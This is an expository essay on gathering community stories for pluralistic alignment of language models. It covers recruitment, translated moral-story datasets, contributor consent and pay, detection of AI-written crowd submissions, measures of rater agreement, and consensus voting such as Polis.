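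Background influenced what people in PRISM wanted to talk about. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and people born in other regions asked about abortion less often than those born in the United States. But people with very different backgrounds also asked the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked the models whether God exists.

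Another approach is to group people by how they judge things. Sorensen's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, reports that such groups are "far more predictive" of people's ratings than demographic groups of the same size. In the experiments, described in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a value profile, a short description of values that might explain them, such as "high tolerance for offensive language". A second model used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. To form groups, the researchers took 100 profiles, searched for the two, four or eight that together best explained everybody's ratings, and assigned each person to the one that fitted best.

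They measured how much a description of a person improved the predictions:

information = H(rating | item) − H(rating | item, description)

Here H is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the rating the person chose. If p were 0.5 without the description and 0.8 with it, the description would be worth 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits.

In a set of toxicity ratings by 160 people, grouping the raters into two clusters predicted their ratings better than grouping them by country. When they were divided into four clusters, every demographic group was split among them. Four clusters also predicted better than the best demographic groupings, which were religiosity for hate speech and ideology for American political opinions. For political opinions, however, a full list of a person's demographics was more informative than their individual profile, because the list included their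 political affiliation. The clusters for political opinions largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the method was given no demographic data.

This comparison favours the clusters because the researchers assigned people to them using each person's earlier ratings in the same task. Someone's past verdicts on rude comments should predict their next verdict better than their country does. But demographic labels are available before anyone has rated anything, so organisers still need them to recruit people and to check whom they have missed. Sorensen and colleagues also consider them important for checking fairness.

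A story project could use both, recruiting by region, language, age and occupation, then asking all contributors to judge the same few cases, such as a guest who turns down soup. If the answers formed four clusters and nearly all the stories came from two of them, the organisers would know to look for more stories from the other two. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people may not want others to infer their values, and suggest letting them create or edit their own profiles. Contributors who write value definitions already do something similar.

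### Stories in translation

Translating stories into a new language is cheaper than finding people to write them. Leteno and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to translate *Moral Stories* into French, producing *HISTOIRESMORALES*. When simply asked for a translation, the model kept the name John and turned "get lost" into a polite word for leaving. The researchers then asked it to adapt the stories to French culture, and finally added 15 examples of flawed translations with human explanations of the errors. In the final version, Jean tips an employee one euro instead of a dollar. Reviewers preferred translations made with the annotated examples in 80% of a sample of 100 stories.

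Four native speakers in France then checked 500 norms with their moral and immoral actions. They accepted 98% of the norms as suited to France. At least three of the four disagreed with the label on 1% of the moral actions and 4.2% of the immoral ones, and they split evenly on another 7.2% of the immoral actions.

French reviewers could reject a norm but not add one, so the check shows that they accept these norms but not whether they would have chosen them. Leteno and colleagues acknowledge that the collection leaves out strong differences between France and the United States, such as those over carrying weapons. Nearly all the original writers lived in the United States, and they had worked from uncontroversial norms. The reviewers were students, 80% of them in computer science.

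The French stories are still useful for testing models. When given the norm and asked to choose between the two actions, an early Mistral model picked the moral one 94% of the time in English and 84% in French. Llama 3.1 8B scored 98% in English and 97% in French. Leteno and colleagues suspect that Mistral was trained on too little French, and do not attribute the gap to a difference in culture.

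They also tuned a Mistral model to prefer either the moral or the immoral actions. Its preferences began to shift after 84 examples, and after 840 it almost always preferred the kind they had rewarded. As in PALMS, a small set of texts was enough to change the model.

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) adapted longer stories about difficult decisions from English into Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. A language model rewrote 345 situations for each language, and native speakers corrected them against a checklist. In a Korean version, for example, the technology company Amazon could become Naver or Kakao. The team discarded some situations that seemed irrelevant to a culture, leaving 1,852 of a possible 2,070 across all six languages, including the English originals. A project about cultural differences should look closely at the missing tenth, because the situations that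 don't make sense in a culture may reveal something about it.

The *MET* method gives a model 37 grounds for moral reasoning, which the researchers, including a philosopher, drew from philosophy and psychology. The model selects those that fit the situation and reasons from them in the user's language. Prompting alone helped one of the three models tested and made the other two slightly worse on average. When the researchers also trained the models on their own successful answers, the average score on the adapted stories rose by 3.7 points out of 100. The correct answer to each question followed from a description of a character's values, so the test measured how well a model could judge from someone else's point of view, not what people in Korea or Malaysia think.

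Lee and colleagues treat each language as one culture, so they group all Spanish speakers together. They found that different grounds helped in different languages, and linked these differences to cultural traditions. Another of their results suggests that language itself may explain part of the pattern. Training in Korean helped with Hindi, and vice versa, by 2.1 points, and the two languages have similar word order. But training in Korean slightly lowered the score in Chinese, even though the researchers consider Korea and China culturally similar.

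Neither team asked anyone to write a new story in their own language, so we don't know what such stories would have added. Adaptation changes the names, the money and the food, but usually keeps the custom the story describes. If a translator adapted Ines's story for the valley, the guest might get a local name and refuse a local soup, but Ines would still put the plates away after the first no. Readers in the valley might accept her as a decent host, but they would be learning how harbour workers behave. Translation therefore suits the shared part of a collection, and local authors should write the rest.

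### An open platform or a community partner

An open platform can reach far more people than workshops could. Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of recorded speech, has more than a million contributors and covers 300 languages, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*. But an open platform depends on people finding it, and its organisers may know little about a contributor beyond what she types in.

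Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *Collective Narrative Grounding*, took the opposite approach and held three workshops with 24 residents of Atlanta. They projected a satellite image of the neighbourhood onto a paper-covered table, and residents began by tracing it and marking places that mattered to them. The facilitators treated the residents as the experts and asked about favourite places before problems. They also asked about particular occasions, such as a person's last visit to an area, instead of general opinions. One resident described walking home from a festival for almost an hour in muddy boots because there were no proper sidewalks.

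Residents added to one another's stories and disputed them, which the researchers would not have seen in separate submissions. In the proposed system, software helps divide the transcripts into individual stories, and residents check the result. Each record contains the full story, the factual claims extracted from it, its status (verified, disputed or retracted by the community), and links to stories that support or contradict it. A story project could use the same format to link Mara's story to a neighbour's objection.

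To see whether the stories contained anything new, the researchers asked GPT-5, a model from 2025, 20 factual questions from the workshops. They report four correct answers, 12 partly correct or vague ones and three wrong ones, which leaves one unaccounted for. The residents' stories contained the missing facts in most of the cases where GPT-5 fell short. The test shows that 24 people can supply information that a very large model lacks, but the questions were about local facts, not values, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether adding the stories would improve the answers.

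The workshops took place at a local university and included nobody over 55. Gao and colleagues warn that such collections favour people with time, access or institutional backing. Some residents were reluctant to tell stories, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between what communities and researchers want.

A local organisation can help because people already know it. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships between AI developers and community groups, quotes a member of one group as saying that no academic institution has such links to the community. The study also found that these groups did a lot of work their technical partners could overlook, including collecting and cleaning data. But a local partner may recruit mainly from its own circle. If the valley's farming cooperative found the contributors, its members would probably be well represented, but the labourers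 they employ might not be.

In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) propose working with existing online communities. They define these as groups with a shared identity and norms, which excludes most crowdworkers, who work alone on short tasks. Community members already debate what is acceptable and have ways of settling disputes. The paper suggests using what members have already written or made as a form of consultation, treating their debates as feedback, and tracking how shared meanings change, with members as partners in the work. It cites r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum, as a warning, because the use of a language model there harmed members whose values had not been prioritized.

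This is a position paper with no experiment, but the idea could save contributors a lot of work. A forum for carers may contain years of stories about when to help someone and when to leave them alone. Its members would still need to agree to the use of their stories, and the forum would represent people who discuss caring online. The valley farmers may have no forum, so a project that wants their stories needs both an open call for people who can find it and local partners for groups the call doesn't reach.

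### What contributors get in return

Peter and Devlin, drawing on 2022 work by Birhane and colleagues, explain that participation is usually meant to shift power from designers towards the people their systems affect. But it can do the reverse, and they warn of "participation-washing", in which a company appears inclusive while benefiting from cheap or free work and giving contributors no real influence. As an example of limited influence, they cite a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for an Anthropic model. Anthropic acknowledged that the public's principles overlapped little with its own, but adopted only one of them in its later models.

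Fair pay addresses part of this criticism. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that averaged 70 minutes, or about £10.50 a person, and *STELA* paid its discussion group members far more. But Kirk and colleagues call participation in their own field "thin" because the people whose feedback improves a model don't usually share in the profits. A project that relies on local partners should also pay them for finding contributors and checking stories. Google Research's *Amplify Initiative*, which collects local data with regional partners, adapts payment and recognition to each region.

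Credit is harder to arrange for stories than for ratings because it can conflict with privacy. Gao and colleagues removed identifying details and replaced contributors' names with pseudonyms, but point out that the details that make a story useful also make its teller easier to recognise. In a small valley, everyone might know whose kitchen inspired Mara's, and Tomas never agreed to be in the story. Organisers should let contributors choose between a name and a pseudonym, and should ask them to change details about other people.

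People may also want to withdraw their consent later. Gao and colleagues note that a story people were happy to tell in a workshop may feel risky once a model can retrieve it and use it elsewhere. Their community reviewers could withdraw or edit material at any time, which works while the stories sit in a database that a model retrieves from. Once a model has been trained on a story, organisers can delete the story from the collection and leave it out of the next model, but they can't easily remove its influence from the current one. If the model is open-weight, they also can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The organisers need to explain this before the farmer agrees, and give her time to change her mind before training starts.

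Communities can also keep control of the collection. Common Voice licenses its recordings for anyone to use, including companies that give nothing back. According to the Open Source Initiative, Mozilla's Data Collective is for communities that want to set other terms and receive fair compensation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* goes further, with a framework that lets community members shape an open model by proposing principles and voting on each other's proposals. A community could use the same process to decide which stories to train on.

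If a community controlled an open-weight model, that would answer the complaint about Anthropic, because no company could set aside the community's choices in its own copy. The community would still need computing power, technical help and money, and whoever supplied them could gain a lot of influence. Peter and Devlin note that other researchers don't think participation has to aim for full ownership, and many contributors may not want to run a model. They may prefer a binding promise about how a company will use their stories, and a way to enforce it.

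Somebody also has to make decisions for the community, and Gao and colleagues warn that local control can reproduce the same inequalities on a smaller scale. If the valley's largest landowners chose the stories, a labourer's account of being a guest at their table might never reach the model. The rules should let him submit it without their approval and dispute a story someone else tells on his behalf.

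## What goes wrong with the quality of contributions, and how can it be checked?

A project can reach the right people and still receive poor stories. The labourer, tired after a shift, may write his account of the landowners' table in ten minutes. Someone who has never seen the valley may submit a more polished account written by a chatbot. Organisers need to know which problem they are checking for, because a check that catches one can miss another or penalise an honest writer.

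### Faults that a reader can see

Carelessness is the easiest fault to recognise. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones in the summer of 2025. In the version for Mechanical Turk workers, 29% of submissions were low quality. Some people answered open questions with only "yes" or "no", and one replied "traffic jam" to a question about handling data. Padding is harder to spot because the text stays on topic. Organisers encourage it when they set a minimum length, since a contributor with a good 60-word story may add a paragraph about the importance of hospitality to reach the minimum.

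Some contributors don't send a story. In 2019, for *Experimental narratives*, Beguš (2023) asked 250 Mechanical Turk workers to continue a story in which someone creates an artificial human and the creator, or another person, falls in love with it. Eight workers wrote personal reflections instead of fiction, and 11 submitted a mixture of material copied from websites. Together, these made up about one submission in 13, before crowd workers had chatbots to use.

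A well-told story can also illustrate the wrong value. Suppose a contributor uses the label "hospitality" for a story about Boris, who cooks his neighbour a fine supper, keeps his glass full and then gets him to sign away a field. A reviewer who hadn't seen the label would probably call this cunning, so hiding the label and asking reviewers to name the value is a useful test.

Stock plots and stereotypes come from people as well as machines. Beguš's prompts didn't specify how the artificial human came about, yet every story involved science or technology. She also found that stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less imaginative than the workers' but more progressive about gender roles and sexuality. A familiar plot does little harm in a collection that needs typical situations. A stereotype does more, such as when a contributor who has never met a salt maker writes about one who is poor, silent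 and wise. Readers from elsewhere may find this character convincing even though salt makers would not.

Contributors may also forget to change private details about other people, such as a neighbour's debt or illness. Other villagers are the most likely to recognise the neighbour, so someone from outside the village should check the story for such details and agree any changes with the contributor before local reviewers see it.

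### How many contributors use a language model?

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries they submitted. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), which has the same lead author, put the share at about a third in a July 2023 study of 168 workers on Prolific. Both studies asked people to summarise text, a task that a worker can easily hand to a chatbot.

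*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven studies and reports a significantly higher share of machine-written answers in those conducted after 2022. The share also depends heavily on where organisers recruit. Using the same short survey on both platforms, Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using an AI model. These figures are estimates based on whether participants admitted using a model and on how they copied and pasted.

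Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on how often study participants get help from ChatGPT with their answers, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and checked whether a conversation took place during each study and supplied part of an answer. ChatGPT helped with 1% of the 712,930 submissions these people made between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of them had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 21 people produced 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate would have been 0.4%.

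A story project should probably expect more than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found that help from ChatGPT was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and writing a story usually takes longer than answering a survey. They also couldn't see use of other chatbots, and three-quarters of the people who shared their histories used at least one other chatbot more than once a month. On the other hand, the participants were weekly ChatGPT users, who may rely on it more than the average contributor. They all lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, so we can learn little from the result about farmers who answer a local call.

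Text pasted from a language model can make contributions as alike as synthetic stories without anybody knowing. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants they suspected of using a model, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, and six named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 chose a scientist or technologist. The others most often named somebody they knew, such as a relative who had died. On a question about drones, the suspected answers were also closer in meaning to one another (average similarity 0.54) than the rest were (0.35).

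Some AI help is harmless, though. The valley farmer might dictate her story and ask a chatbot to correct the spelling, which would leave the details about Mara and the soup unchanged. Xu and Malkin counted such editing and wholesale generation together, because a researcher who sees only the finished text can't tell them apart. A project could allow corrections but ask contributors to send their original notes or recording too. Asking contributors whether they used AI isn't enough, since none of the Prolific participants in that survey admitted to it.

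### When many submissions come from one source

An organised group could flood a collection with stories to make its view look more common than it is. Xu and Malkin found that 41% of their Mechanical Turk participants in the basic version had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This may point to coordination. Similar wording or a sudden burst of new accounts would also justify a closer look. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) suggests comparing responses with one another, especially when recruitment is open to anyone online.

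Honest contributors can also show these signs. Twenty farmers who write their stories at a village workshop will share an internet address, submit them on the same afternoon and quite possibly describe the same custom. A campaign can also be sincere, as when a religious group encourages its members to take part. Limiting the number of stories per person, and per group where the project has quotas, would reduce a campaign's effect without requiring organisers to prove bad faith.

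### Twenty-seven principles for one comic

People can check whether a story shows its value only if they agree on what it shows. Al Nahian and colleagues tested this with the *Goofus & Gallant* comics. They recruited 150 crowd workers from English-speaking countries and gave each one eight items, each a drawing with its text. Three workers judged each item, so the study covered 400 items, about half of those with drawings. From a list of 27 principles, workers chose the three that best described what the boy's behaviour upheld or violated. The researchers had considered letting people write the principle in their own words, but expected the answers to be too varied for a classifier.

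The researchers labeled each item with the principle that workers chose most often. They then measured agreement among the workers with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. The result was 0.54, which they describe as moderate.

Al Nahian and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. People understood the principles differently, and one action could fit several of them. For example, when Gallant studies before watching television, he is being both responsible and compliant. A careful parent with a strict homework rule might see obedience, while an equally careful parent without one might see self-discipline.

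The disagreement left the labels too sparse for a machine to learn from easily, so the researchers used GPT-4o to choose principles for each item. Crowd workers first described each drawing, and a second worker added anything missing. GPT-4o received the description, the comic's text, the 27 principles with definitions, and a note on whether the boy had followed or broken a social norm. It had to name at least two principles and explain them, and could propose a new one if none fitted. The researchers asked five times per item and used the two most frequent answers.

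Two people then reviewed each sampled item and could accept one, both, or neither of GPT-4o's two principles. In a first test of 50 items, the researchers report 91% agreement on at least one principle. In a later sample of 100, agreement was 93% on at least one and 61% on both.

The 93% can't be compared with the kappa of 0.54 because the reviewers were only accepting or rejecting a model's suggestions, as with GPT-4's entries in ValuePrism. Here they had no way to say that one of the other 25 principles would have been better. The switch produced tidier labels, but it may have removed the parents' disagreement about whether Gallant was obedient or self-disciplined. A classifier trained on the new labels learns which principles GPT-4o tends to choose and most reviewers find acceptable. That may be adequate for sorting comics, but it is a poor way to find out what a community thinks its stories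 mean.

### What kappa can and cannot tell

Fleiss' kappa compares how often reviewers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of reviewer pairs that agree, averaged over all items. Pₑ is the share that would agree if reviewers gave each answer as often as they did but assigned the answers to items at random. The correction matters because two people who say yes to nearly everything will often agree, even without reading the items.

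Suppose two valley farmers and two harbour workers read 12 stories and answer whether the host behaved well.

| | Valley reviewers | Harbour reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **4 stories** | Yes, yes | Yes, yes |
| **4 stories** | No, no | No, no |
| **4 stories** | Yes, yes | No, no |

Four reviewers make six pairs. All six pairs agree on eight of the stories, but two pairs agree on each of the four stories that divide the groups. This gives P = (8 × 1 + 4 × 1/3) / 12 = 0.78. Half of the 48 answers are yes, so Pₑ = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.56.

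Within each group, the two reviewers agree about every story, so each group's kappa is 1 and all the disagreement is between the valley and the harbour. An organiser who saw only the 0.56 might throw out the four disputed stories or look for better reviewers.

Suppose instead that on those four stories one reviewer from each group says yes and the other says no, perhaps because two of the reviewers are clicking at random. The overall kappa is still 0.56, because each disputed story still has two yeses and two noes, but kappa within each group falls to 0.33. Low overall agreement can therefore result from carelessness or from a real difference between groups, and organisers have to compare reviewers within each group to tell which.

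The *Goofus & Gallant* score of 0.54 is almost the same as the overall score in this example, and it is ambiguous in the same way, because a single figure for all 150 workers can't show whether people from different countries, or parents and non-parents, understood the principles differently. Similar kappas can also come from different rates of raw agreement. If each person chose one of 27 equally popular options, chance agreement would be only about 4%, so a kappa of 0.54 would mean that about 56% of pairs agreed, compared with 78% in the example. This comparison is rough because the workers actually chose three principles each.

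### Disagreement as information

Google researchers built a collection called DICES to study such differences. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how 123 people in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Most labelling projects use three to five reviewers per item and keep one final answer. DICES keeps every person's answers along with their age group, gender and ethnicity, so later researchers can see who disagreed with whom.

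Aroyo and colleagues still had to remove 19 of the 123 reviewers for apparently careless work, based on signs such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label for every conversation. They checked speed by counting how often each reviewer took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time. These warning signs are sensible, but a reviewer who sincerely found every conversation harmless would also have given them all the same label. The researchers acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere differences from noise.

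DICES also casts doubt on using experts to settle the matter. A safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the crowd considered it safe. The expert may have known about dangers that the crowd missed, or may have been applying a company's rules that the crowd didn't share.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used the remaining 104 reviewers to make the comparison within and between groups. They divide a group's internal agreement by its agreement with everybody else:

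group association = agreement within the group / agreement with people outside it

They measure both with statistics related to Fleiss' kappa. A result above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Each group would score 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 in the first version of the hospitality example and about 0.5 in the careless version. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the group labels among the reviewers many times and count how often a random group's result is as extreme as the real one.

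The real groups were much less united. Association was highest for white men, at 1.26, followed by Latina women, at 1.20, and lowest for Asian women, at 0.54. Agreement within the groups in the main comparisons was only 0.07 to 0.24. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that their measure may be too strict when one answer is much more common than the other. Other measures gave higher values, but a project still won't find two groups as neat as the invented farmers and harbour workers. Low agreement within a group is a reason to check for carelessness but doesn't prove it, since neighbours can sincerely disagree about a guest.

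Ali, Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers. On toxicity, agreement within the groups compared was between 0.33 and 0.44. Raters differed in 85% of cases, though this includes trivial differences, such as between a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale.

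They also trained language models on the toxicity ratings to see what happens when developers discard disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, while using the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039, perhaps partly because little material was left. Averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all, at 0.229, which suggests that the majority vote did worse because it discarded the minority's ratings. The experiment tested ratings rather than stories, and another model scored most of the results, so for a story project it is only a reason not to delete disagreement too early.

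### What the checks cost

Screening tasks can remove some careless contributors before they write much. Xu and Malkin included a question that tested whether people had understood a paragraph. Only 67% of participants suspected of using a language model answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though language models can easily answer such questions. Perhaps the suspected participants used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest. But excluding everyone who failed would also have removed about 9% of unsuspected participants, and a story project might lose a larger share of people who read slowly or in a second language. A short trial story with comments, like the qualification round for *Moral Stories*, would give such people a fairer chance but take more of the organisers' time.

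Blocking copy and paste may take less effort, but it may not stop people from using language models. Xu and Malkin had placed this restriction on the Mechanical Turk workers who produced the 29% of low-quality answers. At least 27.5% of the participants may still have used a language model, and some seem to have disabled the code that enforced the restriction. Recording keystrokes without blocking anything worked better for detection, but it means monitoring people as they type. It could also lead organisers to wrongly suspect a contributor who drafts her story in another program.

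A second person can complete or correct a contribution, as the workers who described the *Goofus & Gallant* drawings did. This works for pictures because both people can see what is missing. But someone completing Mara's story can't see the kitchen, and might add a reason for the third offer that the farmer never had in mind. It would be safer for the second person to correct obvious slips, ask the farmer about anything unclear, and have the farmer approve the changes. This adds at least one more exchange per story.

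Review by members of the contributor's own group is the best way to catch false details and mislabelled values, but it is expensive. If three people each spent three minutes on every one of the 64,800 stories in the earlier estimate, the reviews would take 9,720 hours. At $15 an hour, that comes to $145,800, almost as much as the $162,000 for writing the stories. Small groups may not have enough willing reviewers, and those who volunteer may reject stories that embarrass the group. Organisers also have to check the reviewers, who may use ChatGPT themselves. Sehgal and colleagues found that just over half of the assisted submissions used ChatGPT for choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't examine.

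Tests for near-duplicates cost very little. A simple one, the Jaccard index, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A word-overlap test gives "Mara offered soup three times" and "Mara offered Tomas soup twice" a score of 0.43, because they share three of their seven distinct words. The test finds copied text but misses paraphrases, so organisers may also want software that compares meaning. Neither method can distinguish stories from the same source from independent accounts of the same custom. If ten farmers independently write about a third offer of soup, deleting nine of the stories would remove the evidence that the custom is common. Organisers should have a person read similar stories together before deleting any.

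The precise scores that machine-text detectors give can make them seem more dependable than they are. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six detectors on answers to three surveys. It measured how often each detector ranked a machine-written answer as more suspicious than a human one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best detector on each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93 when a model had written the whole answer without further guidance. Results were lower when a model had only polished a person's words, and mostly close to guessing when it imitated a particular person throughout the survey.

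Wang and colleagues improved on this by looking at each participant's answers together. Models wrote answers of unusually even length, stayed closer to the question, seldom gave very short answers, and filled in more optional fields. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of human participants, the method caught 28% of the imitations, compared with 12% for the best existing detector. It needs several written answers from each participant, so it wouldn't work on a single story.

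Even with the better figures, checking could do a lot of harm when few contributors cheat. The following calculation applies these figures to 10,000 imaginary stories, each from a different person. One column uses the share of assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues observed, and the other uses roughly the share from the early studies of summaries.

| | 1% machine-written | 33% machine-written |
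|---|---|---|
| **Machine-written stories** | 100 | 3,300 |
| **Of these, flagged** | 28 | 914 |
| **Human stories** | 9,900 | 6,700 |
| **Of these, flagged by mistake** | 495 | 335 |
| **Share of flagged stories that people wrote** | 95% | 27% |

At the lower rate, rejecting every flagged story would be unfair to about 18 honest contributors for each machine-written story it caught. People who write in a second language could also face more false alarms than the overall 5%. Many detectors rely on how easily a language model can predict each word, and these writers may use common words and simple sentences, which are easy to predict. They also have more reason to use a chatbot for corrections. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) concludes that detectors give only probabilities and can't fully replace human judgement. A flag should lead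 to a conversation with the contributor, in her own language if possible.

Paying only for accepted stories would give people a reason to take care, which they often lack at present. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for other submissions. Where the visible instructions had prohibited AI, they still paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions that had been either approved or rejected. But if acceptance depends on an AI detector, honest contributors go unpaid when it wrongly flags their stories. Paying per accepted story also adds to the pressure on paid contributors to write what they think the client wants.

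It would be fairer to pay for every genuine attempt and stop inviting people who repeatedly submit junk or undisclosed machine text. This could work well where a few people cause most of the trouble, as with the 21 heavy users on Prolific. Organisers would have to keep a record of each contributor's submissions, separately from the published stories if contributors use pseudonyms. This approach would help less with an open call in which most people contribute only once.

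### A good story about a bad value

Suppose a contributor writes about Anton, whose young son Jonas stammers. At supper Anton makes the boy repeat a sentence in front of guests until he gets it right, and they laugh into their napkins. Years later Jonas thanks him. The contributor files the story under discipline, with the definition "A father who loves his son does not spare him shame."

The story is clear and original, and it illustrates the definition exactly. Readers can't recognise any real person in it, and two reviewers from the contributor's own group confirm that some families there raise children this way. It would pass every check in this section, although it endorses cruelty. Another contributor sends in four misspelled lines about an aunt who puts down her fork and waits for Jonas to finish. A strict screening task might reject this story, though a little editing would fix it.

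Quality checks can't determine whether to keep Anton's story. Reviewers should answer separately whether a story is clear, whether it shows the value as defined, and whether they approve of the conduct. With a single box for quality, a reviewer who disliked Anton might rate the story as badly written, and the organisers would make a moral choice without noticing.

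## How can contributions that conflict be combined?

Most conflicts in a collection will be harder to settle than the one over Anton's story. For example, Mara offers her soup three times, while Ines accepts the first no. Both stories are clear and neither host is cruel, so there is no obvious reason to drop either. Organisers can choose one shared set of stories, keep a separate set for each group, or keep everything and let the model choose which story to follow based on the context.

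### Three kinds of pluralistic model

The choice depends partly on how the finished model should behave. Pluralistic alignment means aligning a system with several different sets of values without reducing them to one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. These can lead to different answers when, for example, a user writes that a guest claims to have eaten already and asks whether to offer food again.

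An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Here the model would explain that some people refuse once out of politeness and others mean what they say, and ask which sort of guest this is. That helps a host who can think it over, but is less useful to a household robot that has to either serve the guest or not. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance if the window includes answers that don't deserve a place.

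A steerable model gives the answer that fits a stated perspective. Its output for input x is M(x, a), where a might be a culture, a school of thought or a value. If a is "valley farmers", the model recommends a second offer, and if a is "harbour workers", it recommends putting the plates away. If the label is too broad, the model may stereotype the group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, so a could also be the user's own definition of hospitality.

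A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of a country's people would offer again, 70% of the model's replies would favor offering again. This suits a researcher who wants to try out a survey on a simulated public. But the host would get an answer picked at random, and the model would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

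Separate sets of stories suit a steerable model, and so does a single collection that gives the context of each story. An Overton-pluralistic model needs the whole range of reasonable stories, so a shared set would suit it poorly if voting had removed either host's story. Separate sets can still produce a joint answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which models for particular communities each contribute a view and another model merges them. The 2026 paper instead trains one small model to give the whole range of views by itself.

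For distributional pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues suggest training a model on more text from the target population, because a model that learns to predict text also learns how often people say things. That would favour putting stories into midtraining in realistic proportions. But later training may undo the effect. Sorensen reports in his dissertation that current instruction-tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, makes models worse at matching a population's answers and tends to narrow their responses to a few answers when many are valid. His alternative, Spectrum Tuning, uses more than 40 datasets of varied answers and improves on current instruction-tuning. A project that balanced its stories carefully would still have to check the model after post-training.

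### What a majority vote does to a small group

Voting is the obvious way to choose a shared set of stories, but it can give a minority less than its share. Suppose 80 valley farmers and 20 harbour workers vote on every story, and a story needs more than half of the votes. Fifty-one farmers can pass a story that no harbour worker likes, while a story that all 20 harbour workers love still needs votes from 31 farmers. If the farmers consistently disagree with them, the harbour workers lose each separate vote and may end up with no stories, despite being a fifth of the voters.

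The voting website Polis uses a different measure to prevent this. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, it first estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree with a comment, and then multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

score = Π (agreeᵍ + 1) / (votesᵍ + 2)

The symbol Π means "multiply over all groups g". Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps the estimate from being extreme when there are few votes. The estimate is 1/2 with no votes, and a single "disagree" lowers it to 1/3 instead of zero.

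Here are invented results for four stories, assuming that everybody votes on all of them:

| Story | Valley approvals (of 80) | Harbour approvals (of 20) | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mara offers soup three times** | 76 | 4 | 80% | 0.21 |
| **A host offers twice, then lets it rest** | 52 | 16 | 68% | 0.50 |
| **Ines accepts the first no** | 12 | 19 | 31% | 0.14 |
| **A host gives a cold guest the seat by the fire** | 78 | 19 | 97% | 0.88 |

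Mara's score is 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21, and the score for the host who offers twice is 53/82 × 17/22 = 0.50. A plain count puts Mara ahead by 12 percentage points, but multiplying the estimates puts the host ahead because the harbour workers' estimate for Mara is low.

Polis groups people by how they vote, without asking them which group they belong to. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines a group as people who tend to agree with each other. A valley labourer who votes like the harbour workers would therefore be placed in their group.

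### The price of agreement

The story about the seat by the fire comes out clearly ahead in the table. It is a kind story, but almost everyone already knows that a cold guest would like to sit near the fire. A rule that rewards agreement between groups favours items that nobody could object to, and there is often the least to learn from these.

The product also gives any group that the software recognises something close to a veto. If all 80 farmers approve a story and all 20 harbour workers reject it, the score is 0.04. Five people who form their own group could keep any story's score at or below 0.14. The Computational Democracy Project intends this, because it wants a small united group to be able to stop the others from simply having their way.

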